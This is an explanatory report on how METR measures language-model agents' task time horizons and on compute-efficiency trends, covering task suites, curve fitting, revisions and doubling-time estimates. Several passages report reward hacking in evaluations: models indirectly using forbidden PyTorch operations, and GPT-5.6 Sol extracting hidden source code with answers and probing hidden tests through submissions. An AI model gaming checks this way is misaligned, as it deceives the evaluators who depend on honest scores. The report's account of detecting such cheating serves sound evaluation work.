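# Are compute-efficiency gains and longer task horizons in language-model agents sustained trends, and how are they measured?

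## What are the two trends, and in what units are they measured?

Much of the argument about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing relies on two measured trends. The first is that reaching a given level of ability takes less and less computation and money. The second is that AI systems can finish longer and longer software tasks on their own, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it. Forecasters extrapolate the trend in task length to guess when an AI system might do work that would take an engineer a day, a week or a year. Falling costs affect who could afford to use such a system.

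### Models, tokens and agents

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts a text piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters in response to the errors. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Some authors report it as log-perplexity. After pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts the parameters according to a score for the result. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in all of this training.

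A developer pays once to train a model, while inference, which means running the trained model, costs money every time someone uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift toward techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Some of the recent progress therefore comes with higher inference costs.

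Companies commonly charge for inference by the token, the unit in which models read and write. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, 100 tokens make roughly 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Input and output tokens can have different prices. Customers also pay for the reasoning tokens that some models generate before the visible answer, so a two-line reply may cost far more than its length suggests.

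An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. The software that supplies the tools and manages the loop is called the scaffold. David Rein is a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the non-profit evaluator that introduced the measure of task length. He described the loop in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025. The model receives its instructions and the state of its environment, reasons about what to do, takes an action and repeats the process. On the longer tasks, an agent at the time took something like 10 to 50 actions, with a good deal of reasoning before each. METR's limit was around 8 million tokens, or some six million words. A scaffold does not make up for a weak model. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fails completely in the same loop.

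### The time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the agent will complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, so the time horizon indicates how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent runs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours for a task that takes a person two hours. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, because many people could divide the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

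Rein says human working time was chosen because older benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) tended to rank problems by how few people could solve them. By that standard, models looked exceptionally capable because they could do olympiad mathematics, yet they struggled with chores only slightly harder than booking a flight. Working time was meant to capture something closer to the number of steps in a task, regardless of the expertise required. Rein calls this intuition hard to pin down.

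### Three quantities that go by "cost per capability"

Writers on AI use phrases like "cost per capability" for three different quantities, and a claim can be true of one but false of another.

Researchers who study algorithms measure compute efficiency by the training compute, counted in operations, needed to reach a fixed level of performance with each year's methods. That level can be a pretraining loss, a score on one benchmark, or a score on a capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. The choice of level affects the estimated rate of progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) criticizes an earlier estimate for tracking the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet's accuracy is a low bar, which tends to make progress look slower than it was.

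Customers care about the price of a fixed level of ability, measured in dollars per million tokens or in dollars to run a whole benchmark at a given score. Cheaper training may lower that price, but so may faster chips, smaller models, more efficient inference or a seller accepting a lower profit margin. A fall in price is therefore weak evidence about training methods.

Spending per task is the number of tokens an agent uses on a task multiplied by the price per token. It can rise while prices fall, because harder tasks take more tokens. OpenAI warns customers that a lower price per million tokens does not necessarily mean a lower total cost, since models differ in how much output and reasoning they generate. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Ord proposes an "hourly" cost to make this spending comparable with wages. He divides the cost of running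 an agent on a task at its 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon in human hours.

These quantities can diverge widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent finishes a one-hour task with 500,000 tokens at $10 per million, so the task costs $5. A year later, a model of the same ability sells for $2 per million tokens and does the same task for $1. The best new agent costs $4 per million tokens and uses 5 million to finish a four-hour task, for $20. The price of the old ability has fallen by 80%, spending on the longest feasible task has quadrupled, and the best agent's cost per hour of task length has stayed at $5. Nobody could work out from these figures how much compute was used to train the models.

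### Exponential growth and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, as savings do at compound interest. Its pace is usually given as a doubling time. A horizon of one minute that doubles every 7 months reaches two minutes after 7 months and four minutes after 14. After ten doublings, or five years and ten months, it reaches 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours), with about half of the increase coming in the final 7 months.

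On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply. Researchers therefore often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 minute to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upward, growth is faster than exponential. If it flattens, the growth rate has fallen, even though the horizon may still be gaining more minutes each month than ever before. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's guide for policymakers, switches to a logarithmic scale because it makes changes in the growth rate easier to see.

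However, equal multiples are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for the AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

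To turn a doubling time into yearly growth, divide 12 by the doubling time in months, which gives the number of doublings in a year, and raise 2 to that power:

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

The table applies the formula to three estimates of the doubling time for time horizons. The last column shows how long an agent's horizon would take to grow from one hour to 40 hours, a working week, if the pace held.

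| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year | Growth over two years | From 1 hour to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.71 | 3.3 times | 11 times | 37 months |
| 131 days (4.3 months) | 2.79 | 6.9 times | 48 times | 23 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.33 | 10 times | 102 times | 19 months |

Shortening the doubling time from 131 days to 3.6 months, a difference of three weeks, raises yearly growth from 6.9 times to 10. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, which is how *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the trend's acceleration, gets from about 3.3 times a year at 7 months to about 10 times at 3.5. Similarly, if the compute needed for a fixed ability halves every 7 months, a developer needs a little under a third as much after a year.

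### How compute and efficiency multiply

Researchers combine growth in training compute with improvements in methods in a measure called effective compute, which equals training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in the reference year and quadruples the amount annually, reaching 1.6 × 10²⁶ two years later. Suppose also that the compute needed for any fixed result halves each year, so that methods are four times as efficient after two years. The new model then has an effective compute of 6.4 × 10²⁶, and matching it with the old methods would have taken 64 times the original compute. Because training compute doubles twice a year and efficiency doubles once, effective compute doubles three times a year, or every 4 months.

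*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval is equivalent to growth by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 per year. The term "effective compute" can be misleading here because the estimate includes only gains from better algorithms, with training budgets held constant.

### What "sustained" could mean

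In the narrowest sense, a trend is sustained if new measurements keep falling on the old line. Even this can be hard to settle, because the tasks may become too easy to measure further progress before the trend ends. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it acknowledged that relatively few of them were beyond the latest models, and in May 2026 it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but its full title still includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

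A trend can also continue without a matching growth in useful work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR describes them as "cleaner" than most paid labor. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is large, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google in which agents reliably complete far shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it is an open question how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to judge.

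A trend could continue for another year even if the budgets behind it cannot keep growing for another five. Rein remarked that the money and compute going into training may have grown exponentially alongside the horizons, and that such inputs "might not be durable". *METR Time Horizons* argues similarly that developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used little of their compute, but cannot keep multiplying it at the same rate once it uses a sizable fraction. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow because data or energy run short, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

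### Why the two trends belong together

The two trends are connected because cheaper inference can make longer task horizons possible. When the price of a given ability falls, the same budget buys more tokens, and an agent with more tokens can test its work, abandon a bad approach and start again. Long tasks require a lot of this testing and restarting.

But rising budgets can also make the horizon trend look stronger than the underlying skill. Ord reports that METR keeps an agent running until extra spending stops helping, because it wants to know the best performance a model can reach. If each new record requires more spending, part of the rise in horizons comes from that spending. Ord explains that if horizons and the cost of reaching them both triple each year, an agent's cost remains the same multiple of a human's. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become less competitive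 with human labor even as their horizons lengthen. Ord compares such agents to Formula 1 cars, which are impressive but offer little guidance to anyone choosing a vehicle for work. Separating skill from spending requires knowing both the length of the tasks an agent completed and the cost of completing them.

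## How is an agent's time horizon measured?

METR times people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve for each agent relating its success rate to the human times. The agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the procedure with 170 tasks. METR has since added tasks and corrected a mistake in the fitting, but the steps are largely the same.

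The procedure depends on human time predicting how hard tasks are for agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with single steps. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates.

### The tasks

The 170 tasks come from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), to measure early models. Each is a single step that takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR could not have extended the measurements back to 2019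 without these short tasks, because even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scores zero on the other two collections. To avoid biasing the selection, METR wrote the SWAA tasks before running any model on them.

In one three-second task, the agent must identify which of four files, run.sh, run.txt, run.py or run.md, is a shell script (a file of commands). In a 56-minute task, it must work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a Python script that does so. In an eight-hour task, it must speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. It has to write custom code for graphics processors and aim to make the program 30 times faster while keeping all its functions.

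An HCAST task consists of instructions, starting materials and a program that scores the result. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers do not train models on them, accidentally or deliberately.

### Timing people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who average about five years of experience. They work in the same computer environment as the agents and earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other testers. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web application, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much for a two-second task.

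METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. This means multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Completion times vary widely, and a few very slow attempts can raise an ordinary average a lot. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), estimates that using ordinary averages would increase the measured task lengths by about 25%.

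METR leaves failed attempts out of its average human completion times, although only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Many people failed for reasons that do not apply to an agent, such as boredom or a lack of relevant expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged testers to guess quickly or to give up and switch to a task they expected to pay more. But leaving out failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the average excludes the people who would have needed the most time. The problem is worst for long tasks, where success rates are often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the testers themselves, a figure they regard as artificially low, though METR paid testers for up to eight hours per task. ErnestScribbler (2026) objects in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR also treats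 these averages as exactly known.

The RE-Bench problems have no fixed endpoint. People had eight hours to score as high as they could, so METR sets the length of each problem at eight hours. An agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR had no usable human completion times for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated them from similar tasks and from quality-control runs that had not followed the strict rules. The measured times also include some overhead. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

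### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the agent on the larger test set. Keeping the two sets separate reduces the risk of tuning the scaffold to the test set. According to METR's methods page, the agent attempts each task six times independently, while Kwa and colleagues used eight attempts.

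Each run has a limit on time and tokens. The token limit varies by model, and has been 8 million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-5. METR checks afterwards whether the limits were high enough. In the original data, most models' success rates leveled off long before the models reached their limits.

An agent can also pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. One RE-Bench problem forbids certain operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and some models used them indirectly, in a way the automatic check could not detect. METR looks for reward hacking with keyword searches, language models and manual reading, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes any scores. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software that runs the tasks breaks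 down and some tasks need repair.

Every run counts as a pass or a fail. For HCAST tasks with graded scores, the pass mark is the target the human testers were given. An agent that passes three of its six runs on a task has a 50% success rate on it.

Some tasks are closely related, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one can often do the others. METR groups such tasks into families and weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n. Nine crosswords would each have a weight of 1/3, so together they would count as much as three tasks with no variants.

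### The fitted curve

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, whatever the value of b. The odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) are (h/t)^b, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds by 2^b. An agent with a large b succeeds at nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and fails at nearly all longer ones, while the success rate of an agent with a small b declines gradually as tasks get longer.

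A program then searches for the h and b that make the observed results most probable. In a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry gives the quantity it maximizes, which is a sum over all tasks:

Σ w × [S × ln P + (1 − S) × ln(1 − P)]

In this formula, w is the task's weight, S is the share of runs that the agent passed, and P is the curve's predicted probability of success. The logarithms heavily penalize predictions near 0% or 100% that turn out wrong. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance on an easy task and the agent fails every run, that task contributes ln(0.001), or about −6.9, before weighting. If the predicted chance were 50%, the same failures would contribute only about −0.7. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore make the fitted curve shallower.

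METR adapted the method from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers. Test designers infer difficulty from everyone's answers, so one person's score can depend on how others did. METR instead bases difficulty on how long humans take to do the tasks, so it can fit each agent separately. This simplification assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, which Fithian disputes.

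An agent can reach a 50% success rate by doing half of the tasks reliably, by doing every task half of the time, or by a mix of the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help with only some of its failures.

### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

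METR also publishes the length of task at which it predicts an 80% success rate. The formula follows from the curve when P is set to 0.8:

0.8 = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

(t/h)^b = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4

t = h × 4^(−1/b)

GPT-5 can serve as an example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's results for it on the original tasks as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The two figures are enough to calculate the steepness:

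4^(1/b) = 137/25 = 5.48

b = ln 4 / ln 5.48 ≈ 0.81

With this value, doubling a task's length divides GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.75. The table shows the curve's predictions for tasks of different lengths.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 137 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
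| 16 hours | 17% |

GPT-5 is fairly typical in this respect. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of b from 1 to 0.77.

The 80% horizon is calculated from the fitted curve, which is described by only two numbers, rather than measured separately. Kwa points out in a note for METR that an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent gets better at tasks it usually fails. Its success rate then declines less sharply with task length, so the fitted curve becomes shallower and predicts more failures on short tasks.

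The formula can produce a horizon for any success rate, but the data do not support estimates at very high rates. At 99%, it would give GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute. Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% horizon properly, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faulty tasks making up far less than 1%. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a two-hour horizon at 50% does not mean that an employer can hand over every task shorter than two hours.

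### The trend line

To measure growth, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line by least squares, the standard method of making the squared vertical distances from the line as small as possible:

ln h = a + c × date

When dates are measured in days, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by c, or 207 days in the 2025 paper. A model's release date is the day its developer first announced it publicly. The original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest substitutes and used the original models' release dates.

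The trend is meant to follow frontier models, those at or near the state of the art when they were released, rather than typical ones. Kwa and colleagues tested 12 frontier models and four that were close to the frontier. By January 2026, METR had measured horizons for 33 models on the original tasks and classed 17 of them as state of the art. The trend may omit some of the best models because METR has limited staff and skips some releases. METR's methods page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measured horizon.

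METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with different data. A program randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and refits everything. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for their trend. The errors for different models tend to move together, because a draw with many easy tasks raises every horizon, so they are more confident in the slope of the line than in any one model's horizon. If every measured human completion time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would not change.

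### The January 2026 revision

By the end of 2025, the original suite had too few long tasks to measure the best agents well. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because task descriptions were confusing, scoring programs contained errors or agents could easily cheat. The new suite has 157 HCAST tasks, 66 SWAA tasks and five from RE-Bench.

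| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of at least eight hours | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of at least eight hours with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| 50% horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 50% horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

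The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, although the model had not changed. (The original figure is a minute higher here than in the example above.) METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A horizon therefore depends on the set of tasks as well as the agent, and figures from different suites are not directly comparable. The revision also lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones, which makes the estimated growth since 2023 faster.

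METR retested only 14 of the 33 models, because some of the rest were no longer available and others had never been near the frontier. It still uses the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when it fits the trend line from 2019.

Adding more long tasks made the estimates for the best agents more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, 26 of the 31 long tasks have no measured human time, so the part of the scale that matters most for new models relies on researchers' judgment.

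At the same time, METR replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch explains little of the change in horizons. On the new tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria, but three other models showed no significant difference.

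In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that affected all of these figures. Its program had included a penalty on b² to discourage extreme values, which made every curve slightly too shallow. According to Barry's note, this inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The suite changed again with the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which also added more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

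### Would commercial scaffolds give longer horizons?

Most of METR's measurements use two general-purpose scaffolds. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. Triframe asks the model for advice before each step, has it propose several actions and rate them, and carries out only the highest-rated one. AI companies have put much more work into their own coding products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If the same models performed better in those products, METR's time horizon estimates would be too low.

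In a note for METR (2026), Nikola Jurkovic compared Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code with its horizon in ReAct, and GPT-5's horizon in Codex with its horizon in Triframe. Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which is close to chance. Codex outperformed Triframe in only 14.5%, which hints that Codex does slightly worse, but the difference is not statistically significant.

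The commercial scaffolds might have needed more tokens, so Jurkovic repeated the Claude Code test with a limit of 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, but the horizon barely changed. Jurkovic also scanned the runs for cheating and rescored some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

The transcripts suggest why products built for programmers gained no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report and an offer to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code discovered at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. People who use these products at work can step in at such moments, but METR's agents get no human help.

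The comparison covers only two models, and METR's versions of the commercial scaffolds still had some flaws. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might also do better in Codex than the standard model, though Jurkovic doubts that it would double the horizon. Earlier METR tests with other models had also found no major improvement, so the choice of scaffold is unlikely to have distorted the horizons much for models of that generation.

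### Limits that METR states

METR's testers have never seen the project before, so they take longer than people who do similar work every day. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real repairs to make to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than one would predict from the maintainers' times. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project well might finish it in a fraction of that time. However, METR's testers are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make their times shorter.

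The tasks are also less messy than most work, partly because a program can check the results. None of the original tasks involves cooperating or competing with anyone, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features that make real work messy. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

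Very long tasks are also hard to build. Kwa describes the horizon as a measure of "serial human labor", so METR cannot make a long task by adding up short ones. A 100-hour task has to be a single connected project, and METR would need skilled people to spend that long on it to time it. Success in such a project is often too complex for a program to judge, so people may have to grade the results.

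## How fast have time horizons grown, and has the pace changed?

Since 2019, time horizons have doubled about every seven months. Among models from 2023 onward, they have doubled about every four months, and METR's newest estimate, from November 2026, is 3.6 months. Growth has therefore sped up at least once. It is harder to say when that happened and whether the pace is still rising.

### The measurements from 2019 to mid-2026

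Kwa and colleagues got the seven-month figure from 12 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025. METR also tried fitting a constant gain in minutes per year and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but both fitted much worse than exponential growth. METR does not use an S-shaped curve, because it has seen no slowdown. Without data from a slowdown, small differences in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

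The table shows the series from GPT-4 onward. An asterisk marks an 80% horizon from the original suite. A dagger marks the month METR published a result. The other dates are release dates.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | – |
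| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 15 minutes* |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 20 minutes* |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 25 minutes* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | about 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | just over 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026† | at least 16 hours | – | – |
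| GPT-6 Astra (new suite) | November 2026† | about a working week | – | – |

The 50% figures up to Opus 4.5 are the ones METR published in January 2026, before it corrected its curve-fitting mistake, so the most recent of them are probably a little high.

Time horizons grew unevenly. They barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, rose twelvefold in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then doubled about every 3.7 months up to Opus 4.5. The confidence intervals are too wide to conclude much from any single step, but the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting date because growth was slow at first and then jumped.

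| Suite | Models counted | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2019 | 196 days | – | 3.6 times |
| Original | since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9 times |
| Original | since 2024 | 109 days | – | 10 times |
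| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | – | 17 times |

Switching to the newer tasks shortens the doubling time by about a fifth, and moving the starting date from 2019 to 2024 shortens it by roughly half. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days in both suites because the fitted line has to pass near the models of 2019 to 2022, whose horizons METR did not re-estimate. METR notes that the points now fit the line slightly less well.

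Growth estimates over short windows also change a lot as new data arrive. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and judged that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. Five months later, using a few more models and a different set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the whole period since the start of 2024.

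At 80% reliability, growth in this period looks slower. The horizon rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to just over an hour for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling every five or six months. However, the two figures come from different suites, and METR regards the long-run trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, so the difference may not be real.

METR first published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, then lowered it to 11 hours and 59 minutes in a March correction. The model came close to the limit of what Time Horizon 1.1 could measure, and the upper end of its interval is twelve times the lower end. Other modelling choices would lower the estimate further. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR tested about a dozen ways of relating success to task length and found that reasonable alternatives reduce recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

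An error of that size affects the estimated growth rate less than the estimated horizon. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, or 7.7 doublings in 35 months, one every 4.5 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 35% lower, the doubling time would be 4.9 months, still well under seven months.

METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to its chart in April 2026. In May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached or exceeded 16 hours, the longest horizon the tasks can reliably measure, so its result is best read as a lower bound. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and on another it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests. Its measured horizon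 depended so much on how METR treated the cheating runs that it adds little evidence about the trend.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite, TH2, which adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in Time Horizon 1.1, where none was longer than 30 hours. Faisal (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. TH2 also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which models still do worse than people.

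The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days that METR found for models since 2023. But it is almost the same as the original suite's 109 days for models since 2024, and longer than the 89 days from Time Horizon 1.1 for the same period. The new estimate therefore supports the view that fast growth has continued, but does not establish that it has accelerated.

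A weakness of the long tasks is that few people have done them. Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. METR had already compared researchers' estimates with the times of people who later completed the same tasks, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the actual time.

Random errors of this kind partly cancel out across many tasks, but a shared bias would not, and it could distort the measured pace if it affected only the longest tasks. Suppose the estimators consistently judged week-long tasks to be twice their real length, and the frontier moved from correctly timed tasks to these within one year. The horizon would appear to double one more time than it really had. An apparent doubling time of 3.6 months gives 3.3 doublings in a year, so the real number would be 2.3 and the real doubling time 5.2 months.

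Shortly after the update, ErnestScribbler checked for such effects by propagating the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves changed much more. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished faster, making those tasks look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart implies.

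### How to test for a bend in the line

On METR's logarithmic chart, a change of pace appears as a bend in the line. With h for the horizon and t for the release date, the two candidates are:

straight: ln h = a + c × t

bent: ln h = a + c × t + d × max(0, t − k)

The bend occurs at date k. The slope is c before k, because the last term is zero, and c + d after it. If d is positive, growth has sped up.

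The bent line always fits past data at least as well as the straight one, because it becomes the straight line when d is zero. Its two extra parameters also let it fit noise. A researcher who picks the date of the bend after looking at the chart will nearly always find some stretch that looks steeper. A fair test therefore has to penalize the bent line for its extra parameters or evaluate it on data that wasn't used to fit it.

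A common way of charging for flexibility is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For n data points, p adjustable numbers and a total squared error of E, it is

BIC = n × ln(E/n) + p × ln n

and the curve with the lower value wins. Time Horizon 1.1 began with 11 models that METR classed as state of the art. With 11 points, the two extra numbers add 2 × ln 11, or 4.8, to the score of the bent line. To make up for this it has to reduce the squared error by more than 35%. A slight bend would not pass, and with so few models a real but modest change of pace could easily go undetected.

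The alternative is to fit each curve only to models released up to some date, then measure how far off its predictions are for later models. This is a harder test for complicated curves, which often fit past data closely but predict later data poorly.

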